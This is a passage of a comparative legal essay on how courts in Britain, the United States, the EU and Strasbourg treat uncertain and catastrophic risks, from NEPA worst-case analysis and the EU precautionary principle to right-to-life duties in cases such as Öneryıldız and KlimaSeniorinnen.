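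The energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, had the new figures when she approved Jackdaw in October 2026. Hargreaves, in *Jackdaw Gas Project Passed UK's Legal Test*, puts the field's emissions at up to 36.6 million tonnes, only about 2 per cent of them from production. Fahnbulleh accepted that the emissions would probably have a significant effect on the environment. She gave them "moderate adverse weight" and energy security "significant positive weight". Hargreaves expects Rosebank to be harder to approve, because much less of its oil is likely to be used in Britain. Rosebank was still undecided on 3 December, according to PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026).

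### The railway in Utah

The leading American case also involved oil. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved an 88-mile line to carry crude from the Uinta Basin in Utah to the national network, for delivery to refineries in Louisiana, Texas and other states. The board's environmental statement estimated the emissions from burning the oil, the kind of figure that Surrey had left out. The D.C. Circuit struck down the approval in 2023 because the statement did not examine in detail the effects of the extra drilling in the basin or of refining the oil.

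The Supreme Court reversed this 8–0 in May 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* describes the two errors the Court found. The lower court had not given the board the "substantial judicial deference" that NEPA cases require, and it had made the board study projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, accepted that more drilling was foreseeable but did not think this made the board responsible for it, because other agencies regulated the wells and the refineries.

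Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result but reached it without deferring to the board. A railway has a legal duty to carry whatever goods customers bring to it, and the board could not refuse a line because of what the trains would carry. Information about drilling therefore could not lawfully have changed the board's decision. She relied on a 2004 ruling that an agency does not legally cause an effect it has no power to prevent.

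Her reasoning is compatible with *Finch*, since Surrey, unlike the board, could have refused permission because of the emissions. Kavanaugh's opinion may go further. Read literally, it could excuse an agency from studying a separate project even if the agency has the power to take that project into account. Lawyers disagree about how literally to read it. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) says that the Court narrowed what agencies have to review. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* says that the ruling "breaks little new ground".

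Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* argues for a narrow reading of the Court's decision. Kavanaugh said that an agency may have to consider related projects, such as houses built next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort. Federal officials who lease public land for drilling have a wide mandate to protect it, so on this view they still have to count the emissions from the fuel. That seems the better reading of what the Court needed to decide, but an agency that wants to assess less can now quote parts of the opinion in its support.

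### The American rule on unlikely catastrophes

The United States once had an express rule for effects that are unlikely but disastrous. From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversaw NEPA, required agencies that lacked important information to analyse the worst case. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied the rule to a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas, and held that the government had to consider a tanker losing its whole cargo of oil. Critics said that the rule led to endless speculation, because one can always imagine a worse case.

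The Council replaced it in 1986 with a more careful rule, 40 CFR 1502.22. An agency that lacked information essential to choosing between alternatives had to obtain that information unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how. In those cases, the agency had to say what was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible evidence and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted scientific methods. The rule covered effects with "catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture and was reasonable in scope.

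This was probably the clearest treatment of unlikely disasters in any of these legal systems. An agency could not dismiss a catastrophe solely because it was improbable, but it did not have to study one that an objector had merely imagined.

A 2020 rewrite of the regulations kept the rule but moved it to a different section. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had authorised the Council to issue binding regulations, and the Council then withdrew all of them, effective April 2025. It confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures and may keep a similar rule, but no government-wide regulation requires one.

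NEPA itself still applies, and since 2023 it has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Congress did not say whether an unlikely catastrophe can be reasonably foreseeable. Objectors can cite the 1986 rule as evidence of what the words have long meant, and the older court rulings remain. But a court may now defer to an agency that reads the phrase more narrowly, since *Seven County* gives agencies broad freedom over what to include in an assessment.

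### Terrorists and nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people living near nuclear plants asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assess the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The Commission refused, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the refusal was lawful.

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group, objected to a store for used nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that a terrorist attack was too far removed from its decision to license the store, that nobody could calculate the probability of one, that NEPA no longer required worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected all four arguments. The court reasoned that the Commission could hardly call an attack remote and speculative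 when it was putting so much effort into protecting plants against one. The Commission could also describe a risk without putting a number on it. Secrecy might affect what it published, but it still had to consider the risk.

New Jersey lost a similar case three years later. It wanted the Commission to consider an attack by aircraft before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence for 20 years. The Third Circuit held that the renewal would not be a legally relevant cause of the harm, because terrorists would have to choose to attack and the agencies responsible for stopping them would have to fail. The court also noted that the Commission had already studied sabotage in general and found that the consequences would be no worse than those of a severe accident, which the Commission had assessed. New Jersey had not shown that an aircraft attack would be different.

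The courts were answering partly different questions. The Third Circuit focused on causation and reasoned that someone else's crime breaks the causal chain between the agency's decision and the harm. The Ninth Circuit was more concerned with whether an attack was a real possibility. The Third Circuit's approach oddly treats a meltdown started by a hijacker differently from one started by a pump failure, though both release the same radiation. It makes more sense when the existing study of accidents already covers the harm, as the court thought it did at Oyster Creek. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement, though *Seven County* emphasises responsibility and so seems to favour the Third Circuit.

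The Californian group gained little from winning. The Commission's staff concluded in a supplementary assessment that an attack would have no significant effect on the environment, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the assessment in 2011.

In 2014 the English Court of Appeal rejected a challenge by An Taisce, Ireland's National Trust, which complained that British ministers had approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in Somerset without consulting the Irish public about a severe accident. The regulations cover "likely" effects, and the judges did not accept that this included every effect that could not be ruled out, however improbable. The minister could also rely on the nuclear regulator to keep the risk very low. Since 2017 British regulations have expressly mentioned a project's vulnerability to major accidents and disasters, but only where this is relevant and the effects are expected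 to be significant.

### Multiplying probability by consequence

The D.C. Circuit demanded more in *New York v. NRC* (2012). American nuclear plants had nowhere to send their used fuel permanently, so they kept much of it in pools of water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concluded that this would be safe for 60 years after a plant's licence expired. If a pool lost its water, the fuel might catch fire and spread radiation over a wide area. The Commission had found such a fire very unlikely and had not assessed the harm it would cause.

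The court held that an agency must generally examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences. It may ignore the consequences only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero. The Commission had also assumed that a permanent store would become available, without considering what would happen if it never did. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Commission was allowed to make an optimistic assumption about waste, but it had at least discussed the uncertainty.

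Simple arithmetic shows why the court was right to insist on consequences. Suppose that a plant has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 100{,}000 = 1 \text{ death a year}$$

Suppose that each year a plant has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people, and the lorries serving it have a 1-in-2 chance of killing one person. If the agency ignores every event less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year, its assessment will omit the accident. It will report half an expected death a year instead of one and a half, leaving out two thirds of the expected harm. Experience is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the chance of the accident over a 30-year licence is only about 0.03 per cent.

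Agencies need a cut-off because analysts could keep thinking of unlikely disasters indefinitely. Lowering the probability threshold helps, but any fixed threshold ignores the size of the harm. Guidance from the US Department of Energy in 2002 advised that accidents with a yearly chance below about 1 in 10 million would rarely need study. An accident at that threshold that killed 10 million people would still mean one expected death a year. It would be better to make the cut-off depend on the size of the harm, so that an agency could ignore a much larger disaster only if its probability were much smaller.

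Other things matter besides expected deaths. Many people would think it worse to lose 100,000 people in one accident than to lose the same number over 100,000 years, because the single accident could destroy a city. Estimates of very small probabilities are also often unreliable, since the model behind them may leave something out. A decision-maker can allow for the scale of an accident and the uncertainty of its probability only if the assessment includes the accident.

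To comply with the court's decision, the Commission stopped issuing final licences that depended on the old conclusion, and in 2014 it published a new study of both the probability and the consequences of pool fires. It still found the risk small, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in 2016.

### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle accelerator, from starting up. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, had built it to smash protons together at very high energies. They feared that the collisions could create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. They argued that the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the collider, should have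 assessed this danger under NEPA.

CERN's physicists answered that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. The plaintiffs disputed the comparison because the products of a cosmic-ray collision usually fly off at great speed, whereas some of the collider's might stay on Earth. Physicists replied that very dense stars would have trapped any dangerous products, yet these stars still exist.

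On 26 September 2008, 16 days after CERN sent the first beams round the collider, the judge in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* dismissed the case without ruling on any of this. NEPA applies only to major federal actions. She held that the collider was not a federal action because the United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no vote in CERN's governing council and no control over the collider.

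Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. The Ninth Circuit held that he had no right to sue, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury and an American court could not have stopped the collider anyway. His claim was weak, and the physicists were almost certainly right. But under the same ruling, someone with a better case would also have to show that the danger was more than speculative before a court would order an assessment, and the assessment is often needed to show that.

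## The EU duty of careful examination and the evidence needed for precaution

The EU courts often have to decide how much evidence a government needs before it acts on a feared danger, because EU institutions restrict products on uncertain evidence and the manufacturers sue. The American court that dismissed the case against the Large Hadron Collider did not have to decide this. The two EU courts are both in Luxembourg. The General Court, called the Court of First Instance until 2009, usually hears such cases first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. Their approach comes from a dispute over customs duty on a microscope.

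### A microscope in Munich

Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese scanning electron microscope. Universities could import scientific instruments duty-free unless a manufacturer in the European Community, the EU's predecessor, made one of equivalent scientific value. The customs office first admitted the microscope duty-free, but reversed its decision in 1982 and demanded 31,110 marks. When the university objected, the office referred the question to the European Commission, which decided that a Philips model was equivalent. The Commission had consulted a group of experts, and later admitted that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other information about the instruments.

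The German court that heard the university's case asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. Until then, the Court of Justice had overturned such technical decisions only for a manifest error or a misuse of power, and the German judges doubted that such limited review was enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), accepted that the Commission needed discretion to make complex technical evaluations, but reasoned that this made procedural safeguards more important. The Commission must examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case", let the person affected put their side, and give adequate reasons. Judges could not tell for themselves whether the two microscopes in this case were equivalent, so they needed to know that competent people had compared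 them properly.

The Commission had failed in all these respects. The university wanted the microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology, but nothing showed that the experts knew those fields or had asked anyone who did. The university had no opportunity to explain its research to the experts, and the Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid without ruling on whether the Philips microscope was as good as the one the university wanted.

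This duty is stricter than the Tameside duty because the Court of Justice decided for itself whether the Commission had examined everything relevant, rather than asking what a reasonable authority might have thought.

### The ban on antibiotics in animal feed

For many years farmers added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Some of these antibiotics, or close relatives of them, were also used to treat people. Since the 1970s scientists had warned that bacteria in animals could become resistant and pass their resistance to humans, and the medicines would then stop working. Nobody had proved this link for the antibiotics that the EU later banned.

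In 1998 Denmark banned one of them, virginiamycin, as a feed additive. Its veterinary laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use that family of antibiotics. But they might need to later. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. In July the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It thought a full risk assessment was impossible until someone measured how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of the transfer, but the committee replied that it contained nothing new.

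In December 1998 the Council, in which ministers from the member states make EU law, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives anyway, relying on the precautionary principle. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, took the Council to court. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the company argued that the institutions had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and had acted from political expediency.

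Pfizer lost its case in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, sets out the court's reasoning. An institution does not need conclusive proof that a risk is real or serious, but it cannot act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". It has to assess how probable the harm is and how serious it would be.

The court divided this assessment into a scientific stage and a political one. Experts first give advice, which must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. If there is too little data for a full assessment, their assessment must be as thorough as possible given the urgency, and must use the best available data and the latest international research. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept.

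Pfizer's best argument was that the Council's own scientific committee had disagreed with it. The court replied that the committee only gave advice and that its members had scientific but not democratic legitimacy, so the Council could reject their conclusion, but only by giving reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council did this largely by relying on the committee's own analysis. It also helped that the committee had written about an immediate risk in Denmark, whereas the Council was concerned with the long term and the whole EU.

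The Council had a weaker case on the rat experiment. The court did not accept the committee's brief dismissal of it as a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own procedures. The Council pointed out that another committee had discussed the experiment, but that committee consisted of government representatives and was not independent. The court said that an institution could do without a proper scientific opinion only in exceptional circumstances. It found such circumstances here because the institutions already had enough information from the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments to understand the experiment.

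Pfizer played down the danger, arguing that doctors rarely used this family of antibiotics, that new ones were on the way, and that resistant bacteria infected only people with weak immune systems. The court thought the Council could reasonably want to keep as many antibiotics working as possible, especially for vulnerable patients, because resistance is "virtually irreversible". It also refused to make the Council wait for more research, because the precautionary principle would be "devoid of purpose" if an institution had to wait until people came to harm.

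In a parallel case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the institutions had not asked the committee about the antibiotic. The Court of First Instance still upheld the ban because the institutions had opinions on similar antibiotics and reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization.

Segnana approves of this combination of strict rules about advice and a wide political choice, which he thinks prevents governments from abusing the precautionary principle. But the court applied its own rules generously. It said that institutions could act without a proper opinion only in exceptional circumstances, yet it found such circumstances in both cases, which it decided on the same day.

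### How much doubt justifies a restriction

In *Artegodan*, decided two months after *Pfizer*, the Commission acted with no new evidence and lost. It had reviewed a group of appetite suppressants in 1996, limited their use to three months because of serious risks from longer use, and found them effective enough within that limit. In March 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw them because experts had come to judge obesity drugs by whether they worked in the long term.

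The Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawal because the Commission had no power to order it. It added that the order would have been unlawful anyway, because a new consensus about the same data was not enough to justify it. The Commission and its advisers had expressly acknowledged that their data were identical to those of 1996, and they had not changed their view of which risks were acceptable. An American agency might have been able to defend a new conclusion from the same data under *Fox*.

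In the same judgment, the court also said that the precautionary principle obliges an authority to suspend or withdraw a medicine if there are serious doubts about its safety or effectiveness. The authority does not have to resolve the uncertainty, but it needs solid and convincing evidence that reasonably raises the doubt. In 2003 the Court of Justice upheld the result solely because the Commission lacked the power to act. It neither approved nor rejected these remarks, but later rulings have repeated them.

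In *Gowan*, the Court of Justice considered a danger that scientists were still unsure how to assess. In 2006 the EU approved the fungicide fenarimol for only 18 months and a short list of crops. The official scientific assessment had been fairly favourable, but some governments feared fenarimol interfered with hormones. Its producer said the science did not justify such tight limits.

The Court upheld them in 2010. It required the institutions to identify the possible harm to health and to assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the most recent international research. If the results are inconclusive but real harm to health is likely should the risk materialise, the institutions may restrict the substance, provided the restriction is objective and does not discriminate. Read literally, the condition of likely harm is easy to meet for any grave danger, because it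 concerns what would happen if the danger materialised. The requirement to assess the evidence, rather than this condition, excludes mere speculation.

Bayer lost a similar case over the Commission's 2013 restrictions on three neonicotinoid insecticides. The Commission had acted after the European Food Safety Authority, its scientific adviser on pesticides, found risks to honeybees. Bayer and another manufacturer, Syngenta, complained that the Authority had worked to a short deadline and had not finished its new guidance on testing for such risks. The General Court accepted in 2018 that more time might have produced more certainty, but held that the Commission did not have to wait. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

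On the same day in 2018, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF, because the Commission had not made an impact assessment. The court did not find that fipronil was safe for bees. The requirement to make an assessment comes from a policy paper published in 2000, in which the Commission promised to examine the costs and benefits of acting, and of not acting, before it took precautionary measures. The Commission had to know the likely good and bad consequences, economic and otherwise, and take them into account, though the court did not require a particular format or precise figures. The court found that the Commission had met this requirement for the neonicotinoids in Bayer's case, but the Commission could not show that it had done so for fipronil.

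### Titanium dioxide and the clumping particles

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a substance presumed to cause cancer when inhaled. The following year the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended a milder classification, as a suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted that classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1 per cent of very small particles. Manufacturers and users of the pigment challenged the classification.

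The committee had relied heavily on an experiment in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the substance. This could be misleading if the rats had inhaled so much that their lungs could no longer clear it, because almost any dust might cause tumours in those conditions. To check for such an overload, the committee had to work out how much space the particles took up in the lungs:

$$\text{volume} = \frac{\text{mass}}{\text{density}}$$

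It used the density of individual particles. But the tiny particles in the experiment tend to clump together, and the gaps inside the clumps make them less dense. If the gaps halve the density, the same mass takes up twice the space, so the lungs may have been overloaded even if the calculation indicates that they were not.

The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 for a manifest error of assessment. The law firm Altius notes in *Titanium dioxide* that the court attributed the error to the Commission because the Commission had relied on the committee's opinion. An institution that relies on its experts' opinion is therefore responsible for errors in it.

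France and the Commission appealed. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in August 2025, according to its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). The Court held that the General Court had exceeded its role by deciding for itself that the density was wrong, which was a scientific question. It still found the annulment justified because the committee had not taken the clumping into account and so had not considered all the relevant factors.

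The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, calls the ruling contradictory and fears that it will encourage industry to challenge other classifications. The Court's distinction is a fine one, because a judge who says that the committee should have considered clumping must first decide that clumping matters, which is partly a scientific question. Here that decision required little science, because everyone knew that the particles clumped, and overload is an accepted reason to distrust this kind of experiment.

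The distinction affects what the institutions can do next. If a court had settled the density, they would have to accept its figure. After the 2025 ruling, the committee can study the clumping and may still conclude that the experiment is reliable. A new classification could face another problem. The legislation requires the tumours to come from an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide, but the General Court had also held that they came from the accumulation of particles in the lungs. The Court of Justice did not rule on that point.

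### The weedkiller paraquat

Most successful claimants so far have been companies, but a claimant who thinks a regulator too lenient can rely on the same duty. In 2003 the Commission approved the weedkiller paraquat for use throughout the EU. Sweden, which had long banned it, challenged the approval and won in the General Court in 2007.

Published studies had suggested a link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease, but the manufacturer had not mentioned them in its application and the Commission's reports did not assess them. In another study, a worker who used paraquat under the proposed conditions had absorbed more than the acceptable amount. The court held that solid evidence which reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is in principle a reason to refuse approval, even if the science remains uncertain. The Commission had failed to examine a possible danger, and the court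 struck down its approval of paraquat. The Commission later made a similar error when it overlooked the clumping of titanium dioxide, though in that case the court struck down a restriction.

In a letter to the European Food Safety Authority, PAN Europe (2026), a network of groups opposed to pesticides, argued that a recent General Court judgment requires the Authority to assess separately each ingredient mixed with a pesticide's active substance. The Authority may well read the judgment more narrowly. If PAN Europe is right, failure to assess even one of these ingredients could block an approval.

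### Whether the courts ask for evidence that cannot exist

Critics can argue that the bar on hypothetical risks defeats the purpose of precaution. The principle is meant for dangers that science cannot yet measure, but a regulator may rely on it only after scientists have assessed the danger, which is harder the less they know. This objection is most serious for unprecedented catastrophes that nobody would survive, because scientists have no past cases to study.

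Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, interpret the precautionary principle much more broadly than the EU courts do. They argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. They acknowledge that scientists do not agree on the size of the risk, but say that it is generally agreed to be above zero and that the harm would be immense. The judges in *Pfizer* would not have accepted "above zero" as enough. Almost any activity could conceivably cause disaster, so that standard would let a government ban whatever it liked, including products it only wanted to stop from competing with those of its own manufacturers.

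The EU courts' decisions answer much of the complaint. The institutions won in *Pfizer*, *Gowan* and *Bayer* with incomplete evidence, and in *Pfizer* they had rejected their own advisers' conclusion. They lost the other cases because they had no power to act, had no new data, ignored the consequences of a ban or overlooked a known fact about the particles in an experiment. None of these defeats was because the science was at too early a stage. The assessment need only be as thorough as possible, so a regulator has less to do when less is known.

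As in *Ethyl*, the institutions can also act on a lower probability if the harm would be more severe, but they still need some scientific reason to think the probability is more than a guess.

*Pfizer* suggests that experiments on separate steps in a causal chain could support action against a catastrophe that has never happened. In that case, researchers had already observed resistant bacteria around the world, and the rat experiment supported one step, the transfer of resistance. The Council did not have to show that any patient had died because of virginiamycin. Expert opinion alone is weaker evidence. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. A survey records what experts believe but not why, so it probably would not satisfy the *Pfizer* requirements without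 an analysis that others could check.

It also matters who has to produce the evidence. EU pesticide law requires the manufacturer to show that its product is safe enough before anyone may sell it, so gaps in the evidence count against the manufacturer. If a product needs no prior approval, the regulator has to make the case for restricting it, even when the manufacturer holds most of the data. This applies to general-purpose AI models, which the EU AI Act lets developers release without prior approval.

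## The right to life and known threats

Complaints under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, usually allege that the state did too little, whereas manufacturers in the EU precaution cases mostly complained that an institution had gone too far. The Strasbourg court has derived two duties of prevention from Article 2.

States have a framework duty to have laws and regulators that protect people from threats to life, including threats from private companies. They also have an operational duty to take practical steps to protect people when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to their lives. A state with excellent laws can still breach the operational duty if officials ignore a danger they have been told about.

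### The police and the Osman family

In 1987 a London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with a teenage pupil, Ahmet Osman. Over the following months the police heard about graffiti concerning the boy and attacks on the family's home and car. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. The family argued that the police had received enough warning to stop him.

In *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities breach their operational duty if they knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals" and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The judges did not want to place an impossible burden on the police, who have limited resources and cannot predict what people will do. But they rejected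 the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach the duty.

The family lost on Article 2 by 17 votes to 3. They listed opportunities the police had missed, such as searching Paget-Lewis's home or having him detained under mental health law, but the Court was not persuaded that these steps would have stopped him. The police had reasonably believed they lacked grounds to arrest him, and the Court accepted that they could give weight to the presumption of innocence.

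This test is in one respect stricter on the state than the Tameside duty, because the court decides for itself what the authority ought to have known. Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the Strasbourg court has consistently made positive obligations depend on what the authority knew or ought to have known.

### The rubbish tip in Istanbul

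In the early 1970s Istanbul began tipping household rubbish on a slope in Ümraniye, above an empty valley. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away. Over the years people built homes around the tip without permission, and by 1991 some stood 50 metres from the rubbish.

That April the district council asked a court to appoint experts, to get evidence for a claim against the city council and the other districts that used the tip. The experts reported on 7 May that rotting waste produces methane, which can explode when it mixes with air, and that the tip had no system for collecting the gas. They wrote "May God preserve us," because an explosion could do great damage to the neighbouring homes.

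The four councils received the report on 27 May 1991. Three applied to have it set aside on procedural grounds but did not pursue the case. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the authorities to fix the problems. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip, but the city council opposed him, arguing in part that it was already planning to redevelop the site. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded. The refuse slid down the slope and buried about ten homes, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. The district council told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it."

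In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had breached both duties. The framework was defective because the rubbish tip had never met the technical standards and nobody had supervised it coherently. As for the operational duty, various authorities had known of the danger since 27 May 1991 at the latest. The departments that ran the tip must have known earlier, because specific regulations covered it.

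The government replied that the residents had settled there illegally and that clearing slums was a matter of social policy. The Court observed that the authorities had left the residents undisturbed for years while taxing them and charging them for public services. It accepted that it should not choose Istanbul's housing policy. But a gas-extraction system, which Turkish regulations already required, could have prevented the disaster without diverting excessive resources. The government could not show that it had warned the residents, and the Court added that a warning without practical measures would not have been enough.

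The judges called the risk immediate, although almost two years passed between the report and the explosion. They evidently meant that the danger already existed when the experts described it and could only grow while the tip stayed as it was, not that an explosion was about to happen.

### What the science of the day required

Tyrnauz, a Russian town in the Caucasus, gets mudslides most summers. In 1999 one damaged its protective dam. Over the next year a specialist institute warned regional ministers three times, and a district official once, that the region needed to repair the dam or at least set up observation posts in the mountains, so that people could get out in time. The region did neither, and in July 2000 mudslides killed eight people.

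In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the parties disagreed about whether the authorities could have known that the mudslide would be unusually large. The European Court of Human Rights did not need to settle this, because with the defences in disrepair a mudslide of any size could devastate the town. An authority can therefore breach Article 2 without having foreseen how large a disaster would be. The Court gave Russia a wide choice of how to protect the town, wider than it would have given for a man-made hazard. It asked whether the government had done anything other than repair the defences, and ruled against Russia because the government had taken no other measures either.

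Officials in Istanbul and Tyrnauz had received warnings about a particular place. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered what a government should learn from general research. Workers at a state-owned shipyard had breathed in asbestos for years. One, Mr Attard, worked there from 1959 to 1974 and died of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos. The workers and Mr Attard's family submitted a 24-page list of publications on the hazard, the earliest from 1912. Malta answered that the danger had become prominent internationally only in the late 1970s, and that nobody had proved the publications were available to the government.

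The Court ruled against Malta. According to MaltaToday's *Government left shipyard workers to face asbestos risk since 1970s*, it found that the government knew or ought to have known of the danger from at least the early 1970s, given the domestic context and the scientific and medical opinion of the time, so ignorance of the research was no defence. The workers had argued that scientists linked asbestos to lung disease by 1938 and conclusively to mesothelioma by the early 1960s, but the Court chose a later date than both. It seems to expect a government to keep up with established expert opinion, but not to act on the first alarming paper.

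The Court found no violation in *L.C.B.*, a British case from 1998. The claimant's father had served near the nuclear tests on Christmas Island in the 1950s, and she developed leukaemia as a child. She argued that the state should have warned her parents. The Court held that the state would have had to do so only if, on the information then available, his exposure had seemed likely to endanger her health, which it had not.

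States may have a duty to inform people about a danger before scientists understand it well. *Case Law, Strasbourg, Vilnes v Norway* (Verdonck, 2014) discusses a claim by former North Sea divers. Diving companies had treated their decompression tables, which set how quickly a diver could safely surface, as business secrets. The Court found that Norway should have made sure the divers had the information they needed to assess the risk to their health, even though scientists were still uncertain about its nature and extent. It relied on Article 8, which protects private and family life and overlaps heavily with Article 2 in cases about dangerous activities.

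### Climate change and the Land of Fires

In April 2024 the Strasbourg court applied these principles to climate change in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. An association of older Swiss women, a group at particular risk of dying in heatwaves, complained that Switzerland was doing too little to cut its emissions. The Court agreed by 16 votes to 1, finding that Switzerland had missed an earlier emissions target and had not quantified how much greenhouse gas it could still emit.

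The Court decided the case under Article 8, but it also explained how Article 2 would apply. For climate change, a "real and imminent" risk can mean a serious and genuine threat to life that is sufficiently ascertainable and reasonably close in time. This standard is easier to meet than the wording of the *Osman* test suggests. On causation, the Court asked whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, even though better Swiss policies could not have prevented the heatwaves. It held each state responsible for its own share.

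The Court did not let four women sue individually, because they had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough. It did let the association sue, for reasons it said were specific to climate change.

*Cannavacciuolo v Italy*, in January 2025, was decided under Article 2 itself. For decades, criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burnt toxic waste on private land around Naples, in an area of about 2.9 million people known as the Land of Fires. Studies had found raised rates of cancer there. No resident could prove that the pollution had caused his or her own illness, but the Court held unanimously that this proof was not required. The authorities had known about the general danger for many years, and uncertainty about its precise effects did not excuse them from protecting people. The Court gave Italy two years to introduce a comprehensive strategy to deal with the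 pollution.

Campaigners for precaution have good reason to welcome this ruling, but the only scientific uncertainty was about how much harm the toxic waste in this case had done, and to whom. Nobody doubted that such waste can cause fatal illness.

The Strasbourg court came closest to imposing a duty of inquiry in October 2025, in *Greenpeace Nordic v Norway*. Norway had issued licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea without assessing the emissions from burning any oil found. Surrey lost *Finch* because of the same omission. The Court held, again under Article 8, that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment, in good faith and using the best available science. For oil, the assessment must cover emissions from combustion.

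Norway still won because it could make the assessment later, when a company applied to start extraction and the state could still refuse permission. An assessment can therefore be timely even if the state has already let a project begin, as long as the result can change the final decision.

### Care homes in the pandemic

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the government told English hospitals to free up beds by discharging patients quickly. Many of those patients went to care homes. Cathy Gardner and Fay Harris, whose fathers died in care homes that spring, challenged the policies, and the High Court gave judgment in April 2022.

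By mid-March 2020 scientists were warning that people without symptoms might spread the virus, though they did not yet know how often this happened. The government's chief scientific adviser had given the same warning publicly. The judges accepted that the government could not have tested every discharged patient, because tests were scarce. But it could have advised care homes to keep new arrivals apart from other residents for up to 14 days. There was no evidence that ministers had considered the danger from patients without symptoms, or had weighed it against the need for beds. The judges held that this made the policies irrational.

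The claimants also relied on Article 2, but lost on that ground. The Strasbourg court had never extended the operational duty to a group as large and loosely defined as all elderly care-home residents during a pandemic, and the English judges were unwilling to extend it that far themselves.

The two results are consistent, because a policy can be irrational for ignoring a deadly risk without breaching the right to life. On the ordinary public-law ground, ministers could have complied by considering the risk and deciding that the hospital beds mattered more. Under Article 2, the judges would have had to hold that the state owed protection to this whole group, and then decide whether it had done enough. *Gardner* suggests that a claimant in England has a better chance with the public-law argument when a risk is plausible and serious but not yet proved.

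### The national plan for a hotter climate

A second English case tested how far *KlimaSeniorinnen* applies. The Climate Change Act requires the environment secretary to publish programmes for adapting the country to climate change. The Climate Change Committee concluded that the third programme, published in July 2023, fell far short of what was needed.

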